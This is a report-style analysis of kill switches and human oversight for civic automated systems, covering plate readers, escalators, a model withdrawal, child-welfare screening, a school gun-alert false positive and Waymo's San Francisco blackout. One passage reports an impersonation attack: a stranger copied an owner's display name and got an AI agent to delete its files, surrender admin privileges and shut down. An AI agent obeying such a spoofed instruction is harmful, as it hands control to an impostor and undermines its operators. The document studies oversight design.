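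In Mountain View, California, the police chief turned off all 30 of the city's plate readers on 2 February 2026, three weeks before the council voted to end its contract with Flock (City of Mountain View, 2026). The city could therefore stop the cameras before settling the contract, whereas Evanston was disputing its contract while trying to stop cameras that the vendor still controlled.

In Grass Valley, also in California, some cameras were reinstalled by accident after the city cancelled its Flock contract in August 2026 and police took the cameras down themselves. They were "serviced and replaced" because they no longer showed a connection, according to a police statement quoted by TechSpot. Flock blamed an automated maintenance system and said the city had removed the cameras before the company finished processing the cancellation, according to CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock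 cameras again after unexpected reinstallations*.

Many computer systems could fail in the same way, because operators often set them to restart any program that crashes. If an engineer kills a faulty AI agent but leaves the restart tool running, the agent may be running again within seconds. A kill switch also has to disable whatever repairs or replaces the system.

### Escalators, chemical plants, railways and distributed AI

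*The Law of Stop* describes four paradigms of stopping, which differ in what a stop involves and whose knowledge it requires. This report adds the examples from city services in the last column of the table.

| Paradigm | What a stop involves | Who can recognise the danger | Similar city system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | One button, with immediate effect | Anyone nearby | A single lift |
| Process plant | A fixed sequence, since an abrupt halt can cause an explosion or leak | Trained operators with instruments | A district heating plant |
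| Railway | Stopping one train and protecting the others | Passengers, drivers and controllers, who each see part of it | A robotaxi fleet |
| Distributed AI | Several cuts, often by different companies | Developer, operator and users, who each know part of it | A phone agent built on another company's model |

An escalator's emergency button works only if someone presses it. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. More than a dozen people passed him over the next 22 minutes. Two briefly tried to help, but nobody pressed the emergency button, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). The inspector on duty was preparing the station to open. An employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and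 the man died ten days later.

The button passed most of the tests above. It had a label, it worked, and anyone could use it without permission, as the transit authority pointed out in a statement quoted in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*. But a long time passed before anyone used it. Video of the accident can't show whether passers-by didn't know about the button, didn't think of it, or each assumed that someone else was dealing with the problem.

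The authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. On 31 July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, as Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports. The rider ahead of her pressed the button, and the woman escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH (2026). *The Law of Stop* puts the time to the stop at about two minutes. The campaign may not be why the rider pressed the button, since the first accident had also been in the news for months and the rider was standing right next to the victim. The neighbouring City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises people to look for the buttons as they approach an escalator. Staff who run an AI system could similarly locate the kill switch at the start of each shift.

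People who ask a vehicle to stop need to know that their request has got through. On current British trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver without applying the brakes, so that the train can reach a platform where people can get off safely. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response. About 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that the crew had received it. A passenger who presses a robotaxi's emergency button should therefore be told at once what the car is going to do.

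Railways also had a rule for lost communication. Crews used to clip small explosive charges to the rails to warn the next train of an obstruction. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. An AI service can follow the same principle if its permission to act expires every minute unless the operator renews it. The operator can then stop the service by not renewing the permission, even if the network is down. But a brief network failure would also stop every unit at once, which is apparently what happened in Wuhan. Longer gaps between renewals could reduce that risk, but they would also let a faulty system run for longer.

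AI systems are harder to stop because no single company controls the whole system. Suppose a city's phone agent uses one company's model, another company's call software and the city's own booking system. The city can block bookings, the software company can stop calls, and the model's developer can withdraw the model. If the city shuts off only its booking system, the agent may still promise callers appointments.

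### When the stop comes from upstream

The developer's switch can also shut a system down when the city wants to keep it running. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to the headline of a news report cited in *The Law of Stop*.

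*The Law of Stop* does not name any public body that lost a service. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers had Mythos 5, so few city services could have depended on either. But a service that ran only on Fable 5 would have been out for 19 days, until Anthropic restored worldwide access on 1 July. Withdrawing an older, more widely used model could affect many cities at once.

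The withdrawal went much further than the order required, because a kill switch can only be selective in ways that someone has built beforehand. Fable 5 already had filters that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and sent them to a weaker model, so Anthropic could restrict the model by subject. It had no equivalent way to restrict it by nationality, and 90 minutes is very little time to build one.

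A contract that guarantees a month's notice would not protect a city from a government order like this one. The city needs a fallback that works without the model, and should test it by disconnecting the model without warning. A menu of answers written by staff would do for a chatbot, but for an agent that takes thousands of calls a week, the city might also want a second model from another developer. One order could cover both developers, so the staff-written menu is still worth keeping.

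### Wrongful stops and missing switches

People misuse switches that are easy to use. The British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Washington's Metro once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

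AI agents may also obey a stop command from the wrong person. *The Law of Stop* describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to delete its files, hand over its administrative privileges and shut itself down. A stop command sent as an ordinary message is therefore a poor kill switch, because a faulty agent may ignore it and an impostor could use it to shut down a working one.

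A city can compare the danger of misuse with the danger of having no switch. Let $f$ be the number of dangerous failures a year that only the switch would stop, and $L$ the loss it would prevent each time. Let $w$ be the number of wrongful activations a year and $W$ the loss from each. The switch does more good than harm if

$$fL > wW$$

Suppose the city with 200 intersections expects an intruder to seize its signal controller once every 20 years, and a kill switch would prevent 1,000 units of loss each time. The switch then prevents an average of 50 units of loss a year. Suppose also that someone activates it wrongly once every five years. If the switch sends every signal to flashing red, each wrongful activation causes 500 units of loss, or 100 a year on average, and the city is better off without it. If it instead disconnects the controller and leaves each intersection on its stored timing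 plan, each wrongful activation causes 20 units of loss, or four a year on average, and the switch is clearly worth having.

These figures are made up, and nobody can estimate the frequency of a rare attack very well. But the city has a lot of control over $W$, because it chooses what the system falls back to. It should reduce $W$ before making the switch harder to use, since any added lock also slows down the people who need the switch.

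Requiring two people to operate a kill switch together is a common protection against misuse. If each is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the other, both will be reachable only 81% of the time. If any two people from a list of four can operate the switch, the figure rises to 99.6%. A failed phone network could make all four unreachable at once, so at least two of them should work in the same building as the switch.

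A switch that stops more should also have more protection. A passenger's button that stops one robotaxi can work without a password, like an escalator's stop button, because a prank usually delays only one car. A switch for the whole fleet needs stronger protection because an intruder could use it to block roads across the city.

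## What a person taking over can and cannot do

The phrase "human in the loop" is too vague to plan around because it covers at least three jobs. An approver decides whether each recommendation takes effect. A watcher lets the system run and intervenes when something goes wrong. A stand-in does the system's work after it has stopped.

| Role | Has to notice | Has to know | Has to be able to | Time available |
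|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | One wrong recommendation among many right ones | The facts of the case, from a source other than the system | Refuse the recommendation | Usually minutes, depending on workload |
| Watcher | A change in a system that may have run well for months | What normal looks like and what each intervention does | Restrict or stop the system | Seconds to weeks, depending on how fast harm builds up |
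| Stand-in | That the system has stopped, and what it left unfinished | How to do the job from the original information | Use records, phones and controls without the system | Until the safe state runs out, then for the whole outage |

One person may hold all three jobs, but skill at one is weak evidence of skill at another. A child-welfare screener who reads each file before looking at the score practises the stand-in's job every day, but an engineer who watches a learned traffic-signal controller may go years without writing a timing plan.

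An approver with a heavy workload may not have time to check the system's recommendations. A screener with 40 referrals in an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes for each. If it takes 24 minutes to read the records properly, even a conscientious screener can check only half the recommendations and has to approve the rest without checking them.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as European data-protection law does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make a federal agency's final decision when its impact is likely to be high. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

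Green's argument against these policies has four steps:

1. Governments allow agencies to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. This protects the public only if that person can recognise a bad output and make a better decision.
3. Most research finds that people can't do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore makes flawed algorithms more acceptable without making them safer, and it shifts the blame to staff who had little say in choosing them.

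An agency can easily get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" every time. Giving the employee real discretion doesn't necessarily help. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges often overrode risk-scoring tools, typically to detain people the tools recommended releasing. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

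Oversight is usually called "meaningful" if people can overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and consider other information. The judges could already overrule it. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and one study found that transparency made people worse at detecting a model's errors. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system, persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

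Green illustrates the last step with an arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed poor detective work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective because they put the system into use.

An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which is another reason to expect oversight to fail in general. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one.

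But someone who is less accurate than the algorithm overall may still catch enough of its mistakes to be useful. Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $a$ the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, and $b$ the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. If all errors are equally harmful, review helps when

$$ae > b(1-e)$$

Consider a reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong outputs and spoils 5% of right ones. If the algorithm is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer corrects four of every 1,000 outputs and spoils about 50. At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer corrects 40 and spoils 45. If a fault raises the error rate to 30%, the reviewer corrects 120 and spoils 35.

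The same reviewer who does harm on a normal day can therefore help during a fault. An agency that tested its reviewers only while the algorithm was working well might remove them just before it needed them. The agency would do better to have reviewers make small checks in normal times and take over more decisions when a monitor detects trouble.

Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, so the argument mostly concerns people who approve its outputs. It does not show that people can't do the work with the algorithm switched off. Judges made bail decisions long before they had risk scores. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before they use an algorithm in important decisions.

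### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test the third step on real decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a score from 1 to 20, based on government records. If any child in a report scored 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the tool marked the report as a mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

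Some database queries wrongly returned zeros for information that the tool used, so some referrals had the wrong score. Most scores were still right or nearly right. The researchers recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what the workers saw and did. The data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, including 19 months before the tool was introduced. They left out referrals without a score and those where workers had no choice about whether to investigate.

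The workers took notice of the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the referrals that would have met the mandatory threshold, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they didn't follow it blindly. They investigated 66% of all referrals the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

The workers did better when the score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the referrals that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. This seems to have been good judgement, because after visiting, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the other cases in that range.

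These results are encouraging, but workers still investigated most of the families that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory. A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the tool should have shown, and even a correctly calculated score can misjudge a family. The paper reports what happened after investigations but not to families whose referrals workers closed, so it can't show how many children in danger the workers missed.

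The workers may never have realised that the scores were faulty. An alarming call gives them reason to investigate whatever the score. Investigating protects the child in question, but nobody repairs the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but warn that workers might also have trusted this summary and stopped checking the original records.

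The researchers think several conditions made correction possible. Workers knew what the caller had said, and they had the access and time to look up the original records, which contained the correct information. They had learned to screen referrals before the tool existed. They could disagree with the tool, although sometimes only with a supervisor's approval. The researchers couldn't vary these conditions, so the study doesn't show which mattered most. The Dutch probation staff who used OXREC had less reason to trust their own judgement.

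Green mentions the Allegheny study as an exception to the general pattern. The study is a good reason not to treat the third step as a universal rule. It also supports the demand for evidence in each case, because an office without those records, that time or that experience could get a very different result.

### Time and practice

A watcher has to notice a problem, understand it and act before harm occurs. Suppose someone watching a car's video remotely needs two seconds to notice deep water, three to be sure and one to press the brake. At 40 mph, the car travels 107 metres in those six seconds and needs another 47 to stop. The water would have to be visible on the video from 154 metres away, which may be impossible at night. The car therefore needs to brake automatically, while a person can decide whether to keep the rest of the fleet off that road.

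Operating the controls may be the quickest part of a takeover. Nobody stopped the escalator at Davis station for 22 minutes, and one passenger in Wuhan waited nearly two hours for help. These are single incidents, so they don't show how long a takeover typically takes.

Emergencies also make it harder to judge automated advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that complex tasks and time pressure may increase people's reliance on such advice. An approver who performs well on a quiet afternoon may be much less critical when 30 cases are waiting.

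A stand-in may also be out of practice. Green cites a 1983 paper by Bainbridge for the claim that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and cause people's skills to deteriorate. The remaining work can be harder because the system keeps the routine cases and passes on the ones it can't handle, as San Diego County's phone agent does with calls. If the system stops altogether, its stand-ins have to handle all the cases at once.

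Staff turnover can have the same effect even if nobody forgets anything. If 15% of an office's screeners leave each year, about 79% of the original group will remain after 17 months, which is how long the tool was in use during the Allegheny study. After five years, only 44% will remain, and most of the staff will never have worked without the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after a tool arrives would correct its errors as well as their experienced colleagues did. They can't answer that from their study, which covered the period when staff were probably best able to correct the tool's errors.

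Neither paper gives a rate of skill decline, which probably depends on how much of the job people still do. In New Orleans, an AI agent now takes most repeat calls about crashes, so dispatchers get 75% to 90% less practice with them. They still handle all other emergencies, which should keep most of their skills fresh. A signals engineer gets no similar practice if the learned controller sets every green time.

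Offices can keep staff in practice by having them make a preliminary decision before they see the system's recommendation. Green cites evidence that this can improve the decisions that people and algorithms make together. It takes longer, but it should also keep staff used to working from the original information. An office that doesn't have time to do this for every case could do it for one in ten. It could then regularly compare its staff's decisions with the system's, which could reveal a fault in either.

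### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

Even a quick and correct human decision can fail to prevent harm. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software called Omnilert to look for guns in video from over 7,000 cameras. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's safety staff review each alert and notify the police only if they validate it. Other administrators receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

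On 20 October 2025, Omnilert mistook a 16-year-old's bag of crisps for a gun outside Kenwood High School. The district gives this timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: two district safety officials and a police official review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17: the principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours.
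- 7:23: the first officer arrives.

At least six police cars went to the school. Officers, many with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched the boy and three friends, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, which summarises a lawsuit the four filed in November 2026. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

The district's reviewers did their job well, but they had an easier task than the screeners in Allegheny County, because they only had to recognise an object in a picture, not predict a child's future. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a similar distinction between diagnosis, where people can in principle find the right answer, and forecasting, where everyone will make some mistakes. People can still misjudge a picture, though. Omnilert's staff had already looked at the image and forwarded it to the district within seconds.

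Human review is especially valuable for a system that gives so many false alarms. According to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, the state's inspector general for education found that 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives. At that rate, 1,000 alerts would include 990 false ones and ten real ones. If reviewers cancelled a hypothetical 95% of the false alerts and 1% of the real ones, they would prevent about 9,400 needless police responses for each gun they missed. Review can therefore be useful even though a missed gun is far worse than a false alarm.

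Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms but could miss more guns. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that Omnilert failed to detect a gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. A district therefore has some reason to keep the software sensitive and rely on people to dismiss the false alarms.

The inspector general found that the principal had seen the alert but not the cancellation and had received no training on Omnilert. These details are second-hand, from UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of an Ars Technica article. In her message, the principal reportedly said the object "might not" be a weapon. But according to the district's timeline, the first officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which left out her doubt.

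The alert may also have seemed more certain than it was. According to the lawsuit, it carried a 90% confidence rating. Someone who didn't know how rarely alerts were real could easily have taken that to mean a 90% chance that the boy had a gun.

### Making a correction stick

A correction should reach everyone who received the first alert, but that may not be enough to keep police from coming. According to the lawsuit, the software sent a cancellation notice to all the original recipients. Omnilert also states in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that everyone who received the alert was notified. If they are right, police came even though the district met that standard.

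The students' lawyer says that the principal overrode the cancellation, while the inspector general found that she hadn't noticed it. Either way, her message restarted a response that the reviewers had ended. According to the lawsuit, the message included a screenshot of the alert, which would not update if the alert was cancelled.

The correction should therefore replace the original alert. Anyone who opened the alert at 7:17 would then have seen that reviewers had cancelled it at 7:06, and a new screenshot would have shown this too. People who receive the alert second-hand also need a way to check whether it is still active. A police dispatcher could call the district's safety office while officers were on their way and radio them the answer, which would avoid delaying the response to a real gun.

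Sending unreviewed alerts to fewer people would also help, because fewer people would need to be told when an alert is cancelled. The inspector general recommended reducing the number of recipients, training staff twice a year and using Omnilert's app so that people are less likely to miss a cancellation. If only the reviewers received the first alert, a principal might learn about a real gun a minute or two later. The district would have to weigh that delay against the risk of another needless armed response.

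Baltimore County Public Schools planned to add reminders to its annual safety training and told administrators to take concerns directly to senior safety staff or the executive director of schools. A call to the safety office at 7:17 would probably have prevented the search. But both measures rely on a frightened person remembering the procedure, while a cancellation shown on the alert would work even if the person had forgotten it.

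Other civic AI systems can have the same problem with copied information. Suppose a caseworker corrects a family's fraud score at ten in the morning, but the payments office had already exported its list at nine. The office will still freeze the family's money unless it checks the current score first.

### Staffed, competent and exercised

Shelby counts human oversight as a real safeguard only if there are enough staff, they are still competent to work without the AI, and they exercise the fallback often enough to keep it viable. If an organisation has closed its manual process or let it decay, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional", even if the official plan includes it.

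In one of Shelby's examples, a financial firm replaces its fixed rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model. If the firm has also retired the old rules and has no other way to monitor transactions, Shelby would have it plan for continuity, perhaps by keeping a maintained set of rules in reserve. A city that retired its stored signal plans after buying a learned controller would have made the same mistake.

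A city can check whether its staff could take over by counting how many have done the work without the system. If an office needs ten people to read every referral without a score, and only seven of its twelve screeners have ever done so, it can cover at most 70% of the work. Hiring screeners who have never worked without a score would not close the gap until they learned to. Some of the seven may also be ill or off shift when the system fails, which would reduce coverage further.

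Shelby developed the conditions as part of a framework for UK financial firms and illustrates them with stylised examples, but doesn't measure whether organisations that meet them recover faster or cause less harm. The conditions are sensible, but they wouldn't have prevented the search at Kenwood High School. The reviewers were available and competent, and they had plenty of practice if the students' lawyer is right that the county gets 12 false alerts a day. A city should therefore add a fourth condition: other staff and systems must act on the decision of the person who takes over.

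## When many units need a person at once

A remote worker can help a stuck robotaxi quickly as long as few other cars need help. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many Waymo cars sent help requests within a few hours that the remote staff fell behind, and firefighters and police had to move some of the cars.

### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local power company, cut off 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the company's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it could go, then wait at the intersection for an answer. The worker sends the car a signal about the safest action rather than driving it, and the car then typically proceeds, according to Axios' *Power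 outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had just begun to deploy its cars. They had worked in smaller outages.

Most of the detail comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Waymo (2026) submitted one. San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), with the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

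Some signals were already dark at noon, and Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. But city records show that the first fire crew reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to spend time moving it to make room for other units. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back to its depot because its own buildings had lost power.

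At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and cars waited longer for answers. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14. City staff called the company's hotline for emergency crews at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire unit on Grant Avenue. A dispatcher trying to get it moved was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the city first told robotaxi companies to keep away from that fire.

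At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report. Waymo suspended rides about nine minutes later. Lurie also phoned to ask that the cars leave the streets, and The San Francisco Standard (2025) raised the possibility that Waymo acted on his request rather than on its own initiative. At 8:24 p.m., he was still asking whether the cars were off the roads.

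Suspending rides didn't clear the streets at once. The city received more reports of robotaxi problems between 6 and 8 p.m. than at any other time that day. Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service the next day, except in places that still had no power.

### How many cars stopped

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had only about half that many cars in the area.

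In more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in the rest, as many as 64 cases by SFMTA's calculation and at least 63 according to SFCTA. Those counts include cars that had parked out of the way. Some of the 1,593 stops had nothing to do with dark signals, such as when a car was waiting to merge in heavy traffic.

The total doesn't show how long the stops lasted. Waymo treats its detailed data as confidential, and at the hearing its executives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

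The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency crews documented moving robotaxis in at least four incidents, but Waymo knew of only two cars that they had moved. SFMTA believes its own count is too low because staff busy with the emergency had little time to write reports.

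Waymo emphasises that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. This is good evidence that the cars could usually recognise a dark signal and cross safely. But a car that crosses nine signals can still block traffic by stopping at the tenth. In January, a Waymo representative told the commission that cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The city's records don't contradict that, but one of those instances was the 40-minute ambulance delay.

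### How the queue grows

Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars around the time of the blackout. That suggests at least 36 cars per worker, but the figures are from different months, and Waymo declined to give the ratio at the hearing.

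A ratio like this can work well on a normal day. Suppose each of 2,500 cars asks for help about every 70 minutes, and each request takes a worker one minute. On average, 36 of the 70 workers will be busy. If the cars ask independently of each other, the chance of needing all 70 workers at a given moment is less than one in a million.

A blackout makes the cars request help at the same time for the same reason. If each of the 829 cars in the affected area sends a request about every eight minutes, those cars alone send about 100 requests a minute.

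If 70 workers each clear one request a minute and 100 requests arrive every minute for an hour, the queue grows by 30 a minute and reaches 1,800. Only the number of workers comes from Waymo; the other inputs are illustrative. The last car to join the queue waits about 26 minutes (1,800/70). Demand is only 43% above capacity, yet any car that asks after the first five minutes waits at least two minutes.

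More generally, let $\lambda$ be the number of requests per minute, $n$ the number of workers, $\mu$ the number of requests each worker clears per minute, and $D$ the length of the surge in minutes. If requests arrive faster than the staff can clear them, the longest wait is

$$W = D\left(\frac{\lambda}{n\mu} - 1\right)$$

The illustration leaves out that a car already waiting can't ask again, which would have mattered in San Francisco. This means 829 cars could never form a queue of 1,800. That would take a fleet of several thousand cars with the same problem. With 829 cars, the number stopped levels off at about 250 within half an hour, and each stop lasts about three and a half minutes. By then only 580 cars are still moving, and they make 70 requests a minute, which is all the staff can handle.

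Even with the shorter waits, about 30% of the cars are stopped at any moment throughout the blackout. The number of stopped cars also grows much faster than the fleet. With 50% more cars in the area, the same 70 workers could still keep only 580 moving, and the number stopped would rise from about 250 to about 660.

In its filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the volume of requests, but other causes are possible. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed, a problem that more staff would not solve. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that the cars may have rejected the remote workers' recommendations, or that the company may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Any of these could have occurred alongside a surge in requests, and Waymo has not published enough data to show how much each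 contributed.

The emergency hotline should have let people reporting blocked roads bypass the queue, but it was also slow to answer. At the hearing, Waymo blamed this on the same surge in requests that had delayed responses to the cars. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

The hotline problem wasn't new, although Waymo described the combination of circumstances to the commission as "a novel challenge". During an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times, spent 38 minutes on the calls and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

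### Shorter queues and safer places to wait

An operator can shorten the queue by adding workers or reducing requests. The table starts from the illustration with 70 workers and 100 requests a minute and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Queue after an hour | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 26 minutes |
| 20 extra workers from the start | 600 | 7 minutes |
| 30 extra workers after half an hour | 900 | 9 minutes |
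| 30 extra workers after ten minutes | 300 | 3 minutes |
| 20% fewer requests | 600 | 9 minutes |
| 30% fewer requests | 0 | About a minute, because requests arrive unevenly |

Cutting requests by 30% has about the same effect as increasing staff by 43%, and it works immediately. Extra workers help much less if they arrive late, because a team just large enough to keep up with new requests can't also clear the queue that has formed.

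The order in which staff answer requests also makes a big difference. If they answer strictly in turn, a car blocking a fire engine at the end of the hour waits 26 minutes. If they can identify the most urgent 1% of requests and answer those first, the urgent cars wait less than a minute and the rest wait only slightly longer. Identifying them is difficult because a car may not detect that it is blocking an ambulance two streets away. The dispatcher on hold has that information, which is a good reason to give the hotline its own staff.

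A car that can move out of the traffic lane by itself waits just as long for a person, but does less harm while it waits. If four out of five of the 1,800 cars in the queue found a parking space, 360 would still be in traffic. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection. He blamed regulators for requiring one.

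Pulling over is harder for a car at the front of a queue at a dark signal, though. The nearest free space may be across the intersection, and the car is still waiting for permission to cross. The car would do better to request confirmation earlier and, if nobody answers, look for a space before it reaches the stop line.

### Waymo's changes and later incidents

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company could also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they ask for confirmation less often. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had also given hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritising problems.

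The alert brings help sooner and the marked area reduces requests, so both should help in another blackout. But some of the confirmation checks may have prevented dangerous crossings, and Waymo has not published how often a remote worker told a car to wait. If one check in 1,000 prevented a dangerous crossing, removing 5,000 checks would allow about five. If remote workers almost always agreed with the car, the checks mainly caused delay.

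Riggs argued after the blackout that the traffic jams could have been resolved if the cars had not needed this extra confirmation. Missy Cummings, who directs an autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, concluded nearly the opposite. She told Reuters, in the article carried by Cyprus Mail, that people need to be there when the system doesn't respond as it should, and that the federal government should require backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. An operator could follow both suggestions by letting cars cross ordinary dark signals unaided and keeping enough staff for the unusual cases, though Waymo's changes mostly address the first.

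A map of blackouts doesn't help with other emergencies. Clark's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported that crowds, not dark signals, caused the gridlock on 4 July 2026, and that some Waymo cars ran out of battery while stuck. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lurie said reports indicated that "public safety manual overrides did not work as designed". If those reports were right, emergency crews also had trouble with the last fallback. Waymo's statement in the article did not address the claim.

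On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). This was an improvement on the December blackout, when the company kept offering rides for almost six hours after the first signals failed. Still, one car blocked a flooded intersection and another became disabled elsewhere. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes a third problem, a car that idled in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside.

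Reducing the fleet is the most general of these measures because it limits how many cars can get stuck, whatever the cause. It also leaves fewer rides for people who need them. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 San Francisco that restricting robotaxis during major events could work for a while but not permanently, since a city still has to get a hospital technician to work.

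The two incidents suggest that Waymo has got better at stopping early in an emergency it can forecast, though neither directly tested the blackout map. An earthquake would come without warning, and Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous technology at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the blackout that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle one.

### When public crews become the fallback

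Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, testified that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Waymo replied that emergency crews had asked to be able to move its cars, and that it wanted to limit how often they had to do so. SFCTA reports that Waymo and the city agree that robotaxi operators rely too much on these crews.

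Waymo has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. The training makes each removal quicker but doesn't reduce the number of removals, and it gives the job to people whose workload rises in the same emergency. On the day of the blackout, San Francisco's 911 centre received 3,978 calls, about 40% more than average. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% more than average, including calls to rescue people from lifts.

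The dispatchers' hotline calls took up about half of one person's time between 3 and 8 p.m. That isn't much for a whole city, but one delayed ambulance could matter far more than all the time on hold. If the transit vehicle that was delayed for 41 minutes had 40 people on board, its passengers lost about 27 hours in total.

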